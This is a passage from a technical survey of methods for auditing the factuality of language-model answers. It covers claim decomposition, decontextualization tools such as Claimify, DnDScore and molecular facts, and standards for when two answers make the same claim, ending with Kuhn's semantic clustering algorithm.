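where $P(C)$ is the share of claims in cluster $C$. Four unrelated claims score log 4, or about 1.39, while four paraphrases of one claim score 0. An unsplit sentence also scores 0, although it is perfectly complete and correct. Huang's NLI model recognised these relations with 99% accuracy, but on synthetic test data made in the same way as its training data, so it may do worse on real answers.

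### Whether splitting has a natural endpoint

Metropolitansky and Larson think atomicity is the wrong goal. The sentence "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" clearly contains two claims, one about each state, but one could also extract "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban", "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists". They see no clear point at which to stop, and they cite earlier studies in which smaller claims did not consistently improve fact-checking. Their framework therefore relies on entailment and coverage instead of atomicity.

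Requiring that no claim on the list follow from the others doesn't tell an auditor when to stop splitting. The rule does exclude "California exists", which one might call a consequence of "California implemented a plastic bag ban" rather than a part of it. But "Curie won in 1911" is logically equivalent to the pair "Curie won in 1911 or it rained that day" and "Curie won in 1911 or it did not rain that day". Neither follows from the other, and each can be divided again in the same way. Nobody would split a claim this way, but logic alone doesn't rule it out, so the auditor has to decide where to stop based on the purpose of the audit.

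Some tools extract only what the text states. Under the prompt in *FactReasoner* (2025), each claim must be limited to information "found explicitly in the paragraph" and should reuse the paragraph's own words where possible. This excludes implied claims such as "California exists" but leaves open whether "born in Warsaw in 1867" is one claim or two. The prompt in *VeriFact* (2025), a system for checking clinical text against health records, defines atomic claims as "indivisible" and requires each to have a subject, a predicate and an object. This definition assumes that splitting eventually produces claims that can't be split further, but Metropolitansky and Larson say there is no such endpoint.

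Grammar gives a more definite rule. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) allows each claim "at most one independently verifiable assertion". Its program flags a claim as too large if it joins two clauses that each have a subject and a verb, or if it contains an adverbial clause or a relative clause with its own subject. In a manual check of 200 claims, the rule had a false-positive rate of 4%, compared with 19% for a search for words like "and" and "because". But by design, the rule skips lists of nouns, such as "Paris and Berlin". It would accept the plastic bag sentence as a single claim, and probably the Curie sentence too, since "won" is its only verb. If the plastic bag sentence were right about California but wrong about New York, all of it would then be marked false.

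Another option is to split only where the parts could reasonably receive different verdicts. Curie's prize and its date should then be separate claims, because models often get the date of a real event wrong. *PACE* (2026), which looks for hidden conflicts in users' requests, has a similar rule for the facts it stores. It splits a statement only if the statement contains "genuinely distinct claims that could be stored or retrieved independently", and keeps closely connected details of one event together.

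This is the most useful of these rules for an audit of truth, but it depends on which errors the auditor expects. The auditor doesn't need to check that California exists, but if a model cites a court case, "this case exists" may be the most important claim in the answer, because models sometimes invent cases. The auditor can list in advance the kinds of detail that should be separate claims, such as dates, amounts and cited works.

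### Splitting to suit the checker

The best size for a claim might also be whatever size the checker judges most accurately. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measure size as

$$\text{atomicity} = \log_2(\text{number of pieces of information})$$

so that a claim with one piece of information has atomicity 0, one with two pieces has 1, and one with four has 2. They started from FActScore's human-checked facts, which they treated as having atomicity 0, and repeatedly merged them in pairs up to 16 pieces. They also split some further, into partly trivial claims such as "String exists", about a book of poetry, and gave these an atomicity of −1.

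They then compared several checkers by their confidence, the gap between the probabilities a checker assigns to "true" and "false". Different checkers were most confident about claims of different sizes, so no fixed prompt can suit every checker. When the checkers could retrieve evidence, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters was most confident about single facts, but a smaller model trained for fact-checking was most confident about claims with four pieces of information.

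Lu and colleagues therefore trained a small program, DyDecomp, to decide step by step whether to divide a claim in two, rewarding it whenever a split made the checker more confident. The paper's abstract reports an average gain in accuracy of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the results show this gain only for claims from PerplexityAI's biographies. The researchers describe the improvement in accuracy as negligible for claims from ChatGPT's biographies. On ChatGPT claims with four pieces of information, DyDecomp produced the highest checker confidence but the lowest accuracy of the five methods in all three checking set-ups. A checker's confidence is evidently not a safe substitute for accuracy once a program has been trained to maximize it.

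Even the gain on PerplexityAI's claims may not mean the checker got better at telling true claims from false ones. Lu and colleagues accept a passage only if the checker accepts every part. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, each independently, a true passage is accepted 90% of the time when split into two claims, but only 36% of the time when split into 20. Splitting less therefore leads the checker to accept more passages, which raises accuracy if most of them are true. Magomere and colleagues found this pattern when they tested DyDecomp on long answers by Microsoft's Copilot. DyDecomp produced fewer than two claims per answer, and 94% of the supported answers were accepted, but only 8% of the unsupported ones were rejected.

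Magomere and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of tuning without this problem. They first trained their splitter, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on splits by a much larger model. They then rewarded it for correct verdicts from the checker, for claims that met a checklist, and for correct formatting. The checklist required each claim to state one verifiable proposition, keep the necessary qualifiers and add nothing. They compared the splitter with several other methods on six sets of text.

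| Method | Average claims per text | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 22.92 | 65.5 |
| VeriScore's prompt | 8.33 | 69.8 |
| DyDecomp | 1.66 | 65.9 |
| Magomere and colleagues | 8.14 | 71.8 |

The two methods at the extremes did worst, although they also differ in other ways. The improvement over VeriScore was only two points, and a model with 405 billion parameters scored 71.1 with the same instructions and without any tuning.

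When the researchers left out the checklist and rewarded the untrained splitter only for the checker's results and correct formatting, it produced fewer claims. Its score rose from 67.5 to 72.7 on the kind of text it had trained on, but fell from 68.6 to 64.9 on a different set of answers. With the full training, the score on that second set fell less, to 67.2. When the researchers paired their splitter with a checker it had not trained with, it still beat an untuned splitter on five of the six sets, but both splitters did very badly on Copilot's long answers.

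A tuned splitter suits someone who has a fixed checker and wants the most accurate verdict on each passage. It is less suitable for tracking models over time, because a new checker might require a different split and change the scores even if the answers stay the same.

### TriQua's separately scored details

Small claims can lack context, while large ones can fail because of a single wrong detail. Liu and colleagues designed TriQua to avoid both problems. They represent a simple fact as a "base triple" of subject, relation and object. If a detail such as a time, place or cause limits the fact, they attach it to the triple as a qualifier. The checker receives the triple and its qualifiers together but reports which of them is wrong.

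Their example has two sentences. The first places France in Europe, and the second gives its population in 2026 as 64.5 million, leaving out the overseas departments. VeriScore extracts two claims, one for each sentence. RefChecker, which uses only triples, extracts four, including the bare claim that France has a population of 64.5 million. TriQua extracts two facts:

- (France, is located in, Europe)
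- (France, has population of, 64.5 million), with qualifiers for the year 2026 and for the exclusion of overseas departments

Each base triple counts as one unit and each qualifier as another, so the text has four units. If the population figure were correct but belonged to a different year, VeriScore would give 1 out of 2 and TriQua 3 out of 4. RefChecker might also give 3 out of 4, but its checker would have to judge the figure without knowing the year. The Curie sentence would become two triples, each with a date attached, and would score 3 out of 4.

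TriQua merges duplicate units before it calculates the share of units that the reference supports. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence about the footballer Ronaldo, who won two trophies while at the club Corinthians. TriQua may extract a fact for each trophy and attach "played for Corinthians" to both. Two of these four units are identical, so TriQua counts three.

To test the score, Liu and colleagues compared it with human annotators' results for 157 ChatGPT biographies from the original FActScore study. These are the results with their main model, Qwen3.5-397B, which did both the splitting and the checking:

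| Method | Pearson correlation | Spearman (rank) correlation | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 0.892 | 0.879 | 8.5 |
| VeriScore | 0.878 | 0.858 | 9.0 |
| TriQua | 0.893 | 0.873 | 8.2 |

TriQua's average error is only about a quarter of a point lower than RefChecker's, and RefChecker ranks the biographies slightly better. With 157 biographies, differences this small could easily be noise. But TriQua had the lowest error with all five models the researchers tried, and its lead over RefChecker was largest with GPT-OSS-120B (an error of 7.9 points, against 10.1 for RefChecker).

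Most of TriQua's advantage seems to come from how it counts claims. When Liu and colleagues scored each triple and its qualifiers as a single claim, the error with the main model rose from 8.2 to 9.2 points, slightly worse than VeriScore's. When they did not merge duplicates, it was 8.5. But the human scores used as the standard were shares of small atomic facts, so a method that counts small units was likely to come closer to them. The test shows that TriQua reproduces FActScore's way of counting fairly well, but it does not show that this way of counting is right.

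Splitting does not necessarily make verdicts more accurate, either. On a collection of mostly short claims that came with evidence, Liu and colleagues' main model had an F1 score of 86.2 when it judged each claim whole and 85.9 when it used TriQua. A smaller model scored 87.6 on whole claims and 83.5 with TriQua. TriQua rejected more supported claims because it rejected a whole claim if any part was rejected. For short claims, the main reason to split is to find out which part is wrong.

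### What goes wrong during splitting

Mistakes in splitting can affect the score of the model being audited. Wanner and colleagues illustrate several such mistakes with the invented sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic". If a splitter returns only "Charles Babbage was a mathematician", it leaves out the false parts, and the sentence scores 100%.

Some tools guard against omitting details when they split a sentence. Tran and colleagues' program checks that every name, date and number in the sentence appears in at least one claim, because a single missing detail can reverse a verdict. The splitting prompt in *The Warrant Gap* (2026) requires that every qualifier and modifier also appear in at least one claim. Neither safeguard ensures that each detail ends up in the right claim.

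A splitter can also invent claims. In Wanner and colleagues' illustration, a bad split adds that Babbage was an engineer and a dancer, though the original sentence mentions neither. The audited model then gets credit or blame for claims it never wrote.

Splitting an answer too finely produces claims that are trivial or no longer make sense. For example, a prompt in *CLATTER* (2025) splits "A blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors" into five facts, including "the doors are paint". Copying this prompt will teach the model to make the same mistake. *The Warrant Gap* describes a related problem with templates that have six fixed slots for who, what, when, where, why and how. A short claim doesn't contain enough information to fill them, so the template produces vague fragments. The paper concludes that a variable-length list avoids this, but that neither very small nor very large claims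 are ideal.

The most dangerous change of meaning may occur when the splitter silently corrects an error in the answer. Huang considers an answer with a false statement about an actor's birth. The splitter replaces it with a true one, so the checker confirms a claim that the audited model never made. A splitter trained on text about Curie could likewise change 1910 to 1911. To guard against this, *FactReasoner*'s prompt includes a warning that the paragraph may contain errors, which the model must not alter.

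Such mistakes can be rare. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked by hand 410 claims extracted from 15 answers. Only one misstated the answer, though another 13 were not self-contained. But the rate depends on the text and the method. Liu and colleagues had two language models judge whether the source entailed each claim. For biographies, the judges passed more than 99% of the claims from TriQua, VeriScore and RefChecker. For longer answers on subjects such as psychology and virology, they passed about 98% of TriQua's claims and 96% to 97% of VeriScore's, but only 91% to 93% of RefChecker's, probably because abstract statements don't fit easily into bare triples.

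Wanner and colleagues recommend removing every claim that the source sentence does not support. This filter removed an average of 4 claims per biography from PredPatt's output, 1.2 from their own method's and 0.2 from WiCE's. Average FActScores rose under all seven methods, which the researchers take as a sign that Wikipedia didn't support most of the removed claims either.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the filter removed only about 1% of WiCE's claims, but the average score rose from 33.0% to 37.2%. The data included refusals, in which a model wrote that it had no information about the person. If every claim in a refusal fails the filter, the refusal's score of zero may drop out of the average, which could account for much of the rise. An auditor who uses the filter should therefore check whether it has removed whole answers as well as bad claims.

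The filter can catch inventions and changes of meaning, including silent corrections, provided that its model compares the claim with the sentence and not with background knowledge. It can't catch omissions, because it only checks claims that are on the list, and it doesn't remove trivial or repeated claims that the sentence entails. To find omissions, the auditor has to check whether the claims together entail the sentence, as Huang's completeness measure does. To find repeated claims, the auditor has to compare the claims with one another in a separate step.

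## How much context each claim must carry

Splitting Answer A turns its second sentence into two claims, one of which is "Eight years later, she won the one in Chemistry". A grader who sees only this can't tell who won, what she won or when. Someone has to rewrite it as "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911" before anyone can look it up or compare it with the 1910 date in Answer B.

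Decontextualization means rewriting a claim so that it keeps its meaning when read without the surrounding text. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2025) lists four kinds of edit from earlier work by Choi and colleagues: replacing pronouns and completing partial names, deleting linking words such as "however", adding a phrase that sets the scope, and adding background information.

### What a claim loses outside its text

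A claim taken out of its text most obviously loses what its pronouns refer to, but it can also lose its date, a condition, or the other half of a comparison. *Claimify*, Microsoft's blog post about its extraction tool, gives the example of a sentence that describes the World Trade Organization's support for trade barriers against members that break their obligations as an exception to its open-market philosophy. A careless extractor drops the condition and returns "The World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers". A fact-checker would probably reject that claim, because there is so much evidence that the organization tries to reduce barriers, but would probably accept it with the condition restored.

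Some of the missing context may be in the user's question. If someone asks for an overview of celebrities' views on the Middle East, the answer may include the sentence "John has called for peace". Claimify can turn this into "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets mark inferred context, which Metropolitansky and Larson consider less reliable than what the sentence states.

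Current prompts are meant to restore several kinds of context at once. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) prompted a small Llama model to split each sentence and then resolve pronouns and incomplete names. The same prompt included instructions to restore omitted relations of time, cause and comparison, add presuppositions, and check that each claim was verifiable.

Restoring context can spread an error from one claim to another. Suppose Answer A had given 1904 for the physics prize and kept "eight years later" for the chemistry prize. The interval is correct, but the rewritten claim would put the chemistry prize in 1912. The auditor would count two wrong dates, although the model had made only one mistake. Keeping the original wording next to the calculated date at least makes such cases easy to find.

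### Molecular facts

Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, argue that atomic claims are often too small to check, and set two criteria for adding context. The first, decontextuality, requires the rewritten claim to mean on its own what the original meant in its place. If $c$ is a claim from a response $r$ to a prompt $x$, and $I$ stands for a statement's truth conditions, the rewritten claim $m$ must satisfy

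$$I(m) = I(c \mid x, r)$$

The second criterion, minimality, chooses among the rewritten versions $M$ that meet the first. It selects the version that the largest number of documents fully support:

$$\underset{m \in M}{\arg\max}\; |E(m)|$$

where $E(m)$ is the set of documents that support everything in $m$. A "molecular fact" meets both criteria.

Their example is a claim that "she" won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. Replacing the pronoun with "Ann Jansson" isn't enough, because a source about a different Ann Jansson could then confirm the claim. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" identifies her better. One could also add her date of birth and her club, but many documents about her won't mention either. If five documents report the medal and call her a footballer, but only one gives her birthday, adding the birthday reduces the supporting documents from five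 to one.

The criteria can therefore conflict in practice. Each added detail helps to identify the person, but it is also one more thing to check against the source. The criteria are consistent in principle, since minimality applies only to versions that already stand alone, but it is hard to know when a version stands alone because that depends on who else shares the name. "Curie won a chemistry prize" fits both Marie Curie and her daughter Irène Joliot-Curie, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1935. Answer B mentions a birth in Poland, which rules out the daughter, but splitting the sentence puts that detail into another claim.

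Gunjal and Durrett automated the choice in two steps. They first asked GPT-4 Turbo to identify the claim's main subject and decide, from its own knowledge, whether other people or things share that name. If so, the model chose a type of detail that would tell them apart, such as profession or year of birth. In the second step, it used the original answer to add that detail to the claim. Metropolitansky and Larson object that the method relies on the model's background knowledge, which may be wrong, and assumes that every ambiguity can be resolved.

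### Evidence about the wrong person

To measure the effect of too little context, Gunjal and Durrett used machine-written biographies of people who share a name, such as the swimmer Dick Hanley and the footballer Dick Hanley. They gave an automated checker the Wikipedia pages of all the namesakes. A verdict on a supported claim counted as correct only if the checker also relied on the right person's page. They tested 726 claims in four versions. Two of these were the "simple" version, produced by a short prompt to add context, and the SAFE version, produced by the more restrained prompt from the SAFE extraction tool.

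| Version of the claim | Average length in words | Correct on supported claims | Correct on unsupported claims | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added context | 7.6 | 77.5% | 22.4% | 68.7% |
| SAFE | 9.9 | 81.3% | 31.9% | 73.4% |
| Molecular | 15.0 | 81.5% | 38.8% | 74.7% |
| Simple | 15.6 | 84.3% | 33.6% | 76.2% |

Without added context, the checker accepted more than three quarters of the unsupported claims. In another 16.2% of all cases, it correctly accepted a supported claim but matched it to several namesakes' pages. All three ways of adding context made this less common. But the share of cases in which the checker found no support for a true claim rose from 1.8% to between 2.8% and 4.8%, which would happen if the right page lacked some of the added details.

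The molecular version was best at catching unsupported claims but still missed 61% of them, and the simple prompt did better overall. The case for molecular facts therefore rests partly on their being more concise. Gunjal and Durrett judged only 25 claims by hand, and found that 13 of the molecular versions had the right amount of context, compared with 6 of SAFE's and 4 of the simple prompt's. Most of SAFE's versions were still ambiguous, while most of the simple prompt's contained too much context.

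A second experiment measured the harm from too much context. One prompt changed "The album was released in 2018" into a claim that the compilation album "Blackpink in Your Area" was released in 2018. A source that confirms the date but doesn't call the album a compilation no longer supports the whole claim. Gunjal and Durrett wrote artificial articles with one such detail missing and looked for verdicts that changed from supported to unsupported. They then removed the cases in which the extra detail was necessary, such as adding "In the US" to a claim about the tax deadline. The remaining cases made up 1.7% of claims with SAFE's prompt and 9.6% with the simple prompt. At 35 claims per biography, that would be about one affected claim in every two biographies with SAFE's prompt and three or four in each biography with the simple prompt.

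### Which part of the claim is under test

Even a well-chosen addition can confuse the checker, because the claim now contains more than one fact. Wanner and colleagues illustrate this with a false biography of the director Quentin Tarantino, which calls him "one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema". Only the decade is wrong. The score for this one sentence depends on when the auditor adds the context:

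| Procedure | Claims | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split only | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Split, then add context | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Add context, then split | 4 | 3 | 75% |

Splitting alone produces "He was a director", which is true. Adding context after splitting changes this to "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director" and puts the same false decade into the other two claims. If the auditor adds context before splitting, the added background becomes a separate claim, "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker". The auditor has already counted that claim for an earlier sentence, so the model gets credit for it twice.

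Their remedy, DnDScore, gives the checker the source document, the small claim and the version with context, and tells it to judge only the small claim. The context shows what the small claim is about. In the Tarantino example, the checker should accept that he was a director and reject only the claim about the 1930s. The researchers' own extraction tool, DnD, produces both versions of each claim. TriQua's qualifiers serve a similar purpose, but they count towards the score.

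The researchers tested these procedures on the biographies that Min and colleagues released. With FActScore's usual checker, the average score was 33.0% for claims without context and 46.0% for the same claims with context. Under DnDScore, the average ranged from 41.5% to 61.5%, depending on how they produced the claims and the context. The highest score came from adding context before splitting the text into claims, a procedure that repeats background facts.

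Checking DnD's small claims with DnDScore instead of on their own changed 17% of the verdicts, nearly all from false to true. For instance, the checker rejected "She has appeared in several television series" on its own but accepted it once the context named Susan Sarandon. A few verdicts changed from true to false. The checker accepted that "the sitcom" starred Matthew Perry, then rejected the claim when the context identified the sitcom as one in which he never appeared.

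A higher score isn't necessarily more accurate, and the checker was a small model with 7 billion parameters. In one example that Wanner and colleagues present as a success, the checker first rejected the claim that Prince Daniel of Sweden belongs to the royal family, then accepted a version that also called him a sibling of Prince Carl Philip. Daniel is Carl Philip's brother-in-law, so the checker approved a false statement. DnDScore's verdict was still correct, because only Daniel's membership of the family was being tested. But if the audited model wrote the details in the context, an auditor who uses DnDScore should make sure they also appear as separate claims, since otherwise nobody checks them.

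### Claimify and sentences with two readings

The methods described so far assume that the missing context can be found. Metropolitansky and Larson designed Claimify for cases in which it may not be. The tool takes a question and an answer and works in four stages:

1. It splits the answer into sentences and attaches some context to each, such as the neighbouring sentences or the headings above it.
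2. A language model discards sentences with nothing verifiable in them and removes unverifiable parts from the rest.
3. The model looks for ambiguity in what remains and either resolves it or drops the sentence.
4. It splits each remaining sentence into claims that can stand alone.

The third stage deals with two kinds of ambiguity. Referential ambiguity is uncertainty about what a word or phrase refers to. In "They will update the policy next year", it is unclear who "they" are, which policy is meant, and which year. A sentence is structurally ambiguous when its grammar allows more than one reading. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B". This could mean that both advances happened at both companies, or that the energy advance happened at A and the agricultural one at B.

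The model has to estimate whether a group of readers would probably agree on one reading, given the question and the context. If the context mentions that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces water use on farms, readers would probably choose the second reading. If the context only describes both companies as "environmental pioneers", readers would have no basis for choosing, and Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated". The tool also leaves an abbreviation or partial name unchanged if the full form isn't in the question or context, because a guess could be wrong. Magomere and colleagues use similar rules in their prompt, which has the model stop and return "Cannot be decontextualized" when several reasonable meanings remain.

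How often Claimify drops a sentence for this reason depends on the model it uses. On the same set of Copilot answers, the rate was 2.4% with DeepSeek-V3, 3.2% with GPT-4o and 5.4% with Mistral Large. Metropolitansky and Larson did not measure how accurately the models detect ambiguity, so it isn't clear whether Mistral Large caught more of the ambiguous sentences or flagged more clear ones by mistake.

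### What an audit loses by dropping them

Claimify drops the whole sentence even if only part of it is ambiguous. Microsoft describes a GPT-4o answer about floods in Derna, Libya, which said the U.N. had found that contaminated water made many residents ill, "highlighting the need for improved water management". The last phrase could be the U.N.'s conclusion or GPT-4o's own remark. Claimify discarded the entire sentence, including the finding about illness, which is the same on both readings. If GPT-4o had invented that finding, the audit would have missed it.

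An auditor could instead keep what all the readings have in common. For the Libyan sentence, this is the U.N.'s finding. For the two companies, it is that AI has advanced renewable energy at Company A and sustainable agriculture at Company B. The first reading entails the second, although Microsoft calls them mutually exclusive. If the readings share nothing useful, the auditor could check each one. If all are true or all are false, the ambiguity doesn't affect the verdict. If only some are true, the sentence will mislead some readers, and the auditor could report it as ambiguous instead of leaving it out.

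Dropping ambiguous sentences, like dropping vague ones, can favour a model that avoids definite claims. If 2% to 5% of sentences are dropped, the average effect is probably small, but it could be larger in legal or technical answers, where long sentences have more possible readings. In a consistency audit, any conflict between a dropped sentence and other claims goes uncounted.

Resolving vague wording can also introduce errors. In the sentence after the one about contaminated water, GPT-4o wrote that countries like Afghanistan and Sudan have had "similar challenges" to Libya's. Claimify turned this into six claims, including that Sudan has experienced challenges related to contaminated water. The original wording may not have meant anything so specific, and one vague sentence now counts six times in the score.

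A claim can lack necessary context even when it contains no ambiguous phrase. "The unemployment rate decreased in California" has no date, so whether it is true depends on the period. Metropolitansky and Larson acknowledge that Claimify may let this sentence through. They would like every claim to include a date, but so many texts leave dates out that rejecting all such sentences would make the tool much less useful.

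### Testing whether missing context matters

People often disagree about whether a claim has enough context. Metropolitansky and Larson argue against asking them this, because missing context matters only if it would change the result of the fact-check. In their example, a sentence about a podcast episode on electric vehicles contrasts the host's free-market views with John Smith's support for government regulations. An extractor returns "John Smith supports government regulations". This seems to stand alone, but a search might find that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare. The checker would then reject the claim, although nothing it found contradicts the original sentence.

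A claim can also leave out a name and still be checkable. The claim that "the court" helped secure Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount doesn't say which court, but only the US Supreme Court fits, so a checker will still find the right evidence.

Their test therefore compares each claim with its fullest version, which contains all the context that the answer and question provide. For John Smith, the fullest version would mention the episode and its subject. The test searches for evidence separately for each version and checks whether it supports them. There are seven possible results, shown here with Claimify's share of each when the evidence came from Google:

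| Result | Claim | Fullest version | Does the claim's evidence support the fullest version? | Acceptable? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Already the fullest version | – | – | Yes | 16.3% |
| 2 | Supported | Supported | Yes | Yes | 47.6% |
| 3 | Supported | Supported | No | No | 7.9% |
| 4 | Supported | Not supported | Yes | Yes | 5.8% |
| 5 | Supported | Not supported | No | No | 6.5% |
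| 6 | Not supported | Supported | – | No | 5.0% |
| 7 | Not supported | Not supported | – | Yes | 10.8% |

John Smith's case would be result 6. Result 4 is acceptable because the search for the shorter claim found evidence that supports both versions, while the search for the fullest version failed.

Result 3 covers claims that get the right verdict for the wrong reason. Suppose an extractor shortens "Miller has been described as the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies" to "Miller has been described as an architect". A search for the short claim might find a John Miller who designs buildings, while a search for the full sentence finds Stephen Miller, Trump's adviser. Both versions are judged supported, so the score doesn't change. But an auditor who cites the evidence for the short claim would cite a page about the wrong man, and the same mistake could easily confirm a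 false claim.

Metropolitansky and Larson ran the test on Claimify and three competing tools, using Google and Bing. They also checked how many claims the source text entails. As in their coverage test, GPT-4o ran the tools and acted as the judge.

| Tool | Claims that the text entails | Claims with no context missing | Acceptable results, Google | Acceptable results, Bing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
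| Claimify | 99.0% | 16.3% | 80.6% | 80.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 13.2% | 78.3% | 79.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 10.4% | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 12.9% | 78.4% | 78.6% |

Claimify led on context by only one to two points, and with Bing its lead over VeriScore wasn't statistically significant. For every tool, about a fifth of the claims had an unacceptable result. The tools differed more on entailment. About one in nine of DnD's claims didn't follow from the text, while VeriScore and Claimify were practically equal.

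Claimify's stage for handling ambiguity did not improve the context results. Using Bing, Claimify had 80.5% acceptable results with the stage and 80.9% without it, which is not a significant difference. However, removing the stage reduced the coverage score from 83.7 to 75.9 and entailment from 99.0% to 98.3%.

The test is also biased towards long claims. A claim that contains all available context counts as acceptable, so a tool that always returned the fullest version would score 100%. Gunjal and Durrett's minimality criterion would reject many of those claims. An auditor who uses the test to choose a tool should also check how often a single added detail causes a true claim to fail.

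Rates of missing context are much lower when people or models judge the claims by reading them. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* reports a manual check of 410 claims, of which 3.2% needed the surrounding text, although the prompt had told the splitter, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to make every claim stand alone. The two judge models that Liu and colleagues used rated 97% to 99% of VeriScore's claims as self-contained, 94% to 98% of TriQua's and 91% to 98% of RefChecker's. The judges did not penalize ambiguity that was already in the source, and the researchers noticed that VeriScore sometimes made claims self-contained by adding context that the source didn't contain.

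Unreliable searches probably explain part of the gap between these figures and the one-fifth of unacceptable results, since two searches on the same subject can return different pages. But a reader who sees only the extracted claim would also accept "John Smith supports government regulations", because nothing in it looks incomplete. To find such cases, the auditor has to compare the claim with the original answer.

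## When two wordings make the same claim

Before counting claims or checking whether answers agree, an auditor has to decide when two wordings make the same claim. Suppose the auditor asks a model three times when Marie Curie won her Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and gets "1911", "She received it in 1911" and "1910". All three answers are worded differently, but the first two make the same claim. The same problem comes up within a single long answer, where a model may state a fact in the introduction and repeat it in other words at the end.

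### Three standards of sameness

Philosophers who believe in propositions disagree about when two sentences express the same one. By the coarsest standard, two sentences express the same proposition if they are true in exactly the same possible circumstances. "Curie was older than Einstein" and "Einstein was younger than Curie" meet this standard. But a mathematical truth holds in every possible circumstance, so this standard counts all such truths as one proposition. "2 + 2 = 4" would then make the same claim as "There are infinitely many prime numbers". The standard also counts all impossible statements as one proposition, so a model that made two unrelated mistakes in arithmetic would have made only one false claim.

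A finer standard requires the two sentences to combine the same things, properties and relations in the same way. The two mathematical truths are then different claims, because one is about a sum and the other is about primes. Replacing a name with another name for the same thing doesn't change the claim.

Frege proposed a test that does take account of names. Two sentences express different thoughts if a rational person who understands both could accept one while doubting the other. In the usual example, "Hesperus" is a Greek name for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star, both of which are the planet Venus. Someone who doesn't know this could accept that Hesperus is a planet and doubt that Phosphorus is one.

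| Pair of sentences | Same circumstances | Same structure and referents | Frege's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hesperus is a planet" / "Phosphorus is a planet" | Same | Same | Different |
| "Curie discovered polonium" / "Polonium was discovered by Curie" | Same | Same | Same |
| "2 + 2 = 4" / "There are infinitely many primes" | Same | Different | Different |

The active and passive sentences about polonium make the same claim under all three standards, as long as "structure" in the structural standard means who did what to what. An auditor needs this meaning, because if "structure" meant grammatical form, every change of grammar would create a new claim.

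The structural standard suits a truth audit best. Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet, so one check settles two claims that differ only in which name they use. The standard still counts different mathematical claims separately.

Frege's test suits a consistency audit better, because it depends only on what the words mean and not on facts the model may not have learned. "Hesperus is a planet" and "Phosphorus is not a planet" can't both be true, but a model may produce both because it hasn't learned that the two names refer to Venus. Merging the names in advance would make this look the same as accepting and denying a single sentence. However, Frege's test also treats harmless differences as separate claims. A model that names the writer of *Middlemarch* as George Eliot one day and Mary Ann Evans the next has given two answers by this test, although both names refer to the same woman.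 The auditor therefore shouldn't treat every additional answer as a conflict, and can list known aliases and merge them openly.

### Mutual entailment, given the question

Most tools use a simpler rule and treat two answers as the same claim if each entails the other. Under strict entailment, this is the coarsest standard again, because two texts that entail each other are true in exactly the same circumstances. In practice, the people and models that label entailment go by what an ordinary reader would infer. They would probably label the sum and the statement about primes "neutral", and their label for Hesperus and Phosphorus would depend on whether they had learned that both names refer to Venus.

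The comparison has to include the question, because short answers often don't state a complete claim. "1911" entails nothing by itself, but as answers to "When did Curie win her Nobel Prize in Chemistry?", "1911" and "She received it in 1911" entail each other.

Two common ways to include the question are to put it in front of both answers before giving them to an NLI model, and to prompt a general language model with the question and both answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a prompt of the second kind from earlier work. The model has to judge whether the first answer "semantically" entails the second, choosing from entailment, contradiction and neutral. The tool then has to run the prompt again with the answers swapped.

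McCabe and colleagues gave an NLI model only the answers, not the question. This took less compute, and in their tests it did about as well as a language model that was also given the question. But in their main experiments they told the models to answer in a complete sentence, which usually repeats the relevant part of the question. An auditor who collects one-word answers can't rely on them to include that context.

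Mutual entailment puts a claim and its hedged version in different groups, because "Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*" doesn't follow from "It is very likely that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*". Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) needed to ignore this difference in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. They trained models to add hedges and wanted to know whether the training had also changed the answers themselves. For each question, they pooled 20 responses from the model before training with 20 from after it, and grouped them by meaning.

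Ignoring hedges makes sense when the aim is to find out which name a model produces, but it is harder to defend in an audit of what the model asserts. One of the trained model's answers was that it is "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley directed *Two of Us*. An auditor who removes the hedge would group this answer with "Bryan Elsley directed *Two of Us*", although a reader would take it to suggest the opposite. It is safer to group the answers by content and record the strength of each hedge alongside.

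### Kuhn's clustering algorithm

A rule for pairs doesn't yet sort a whole set of answers into groups. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar published the standard method for this in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), where they used the groups to measure how much a model's answers vary. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
2. Take the next answer and compare it with one member of the first existing group.
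3. Attach the question to both answers, and ask an NLI model whether the group's member entails the new answer and whether the new answer entails the member.
4. If both results are "entailment", add the new answer to that group. Otherwise, repeat the comparison with one member of the next group.
5. If the new answer matches none of the groups, start a new group with it.
6. Continue until every answer belongs to a group.

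Comparing each answer with only one member per group saves time. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and the algorithm has to check every pair only if each answer has a different meaning. If all ten mean the same thing, nine comparisons are enough.

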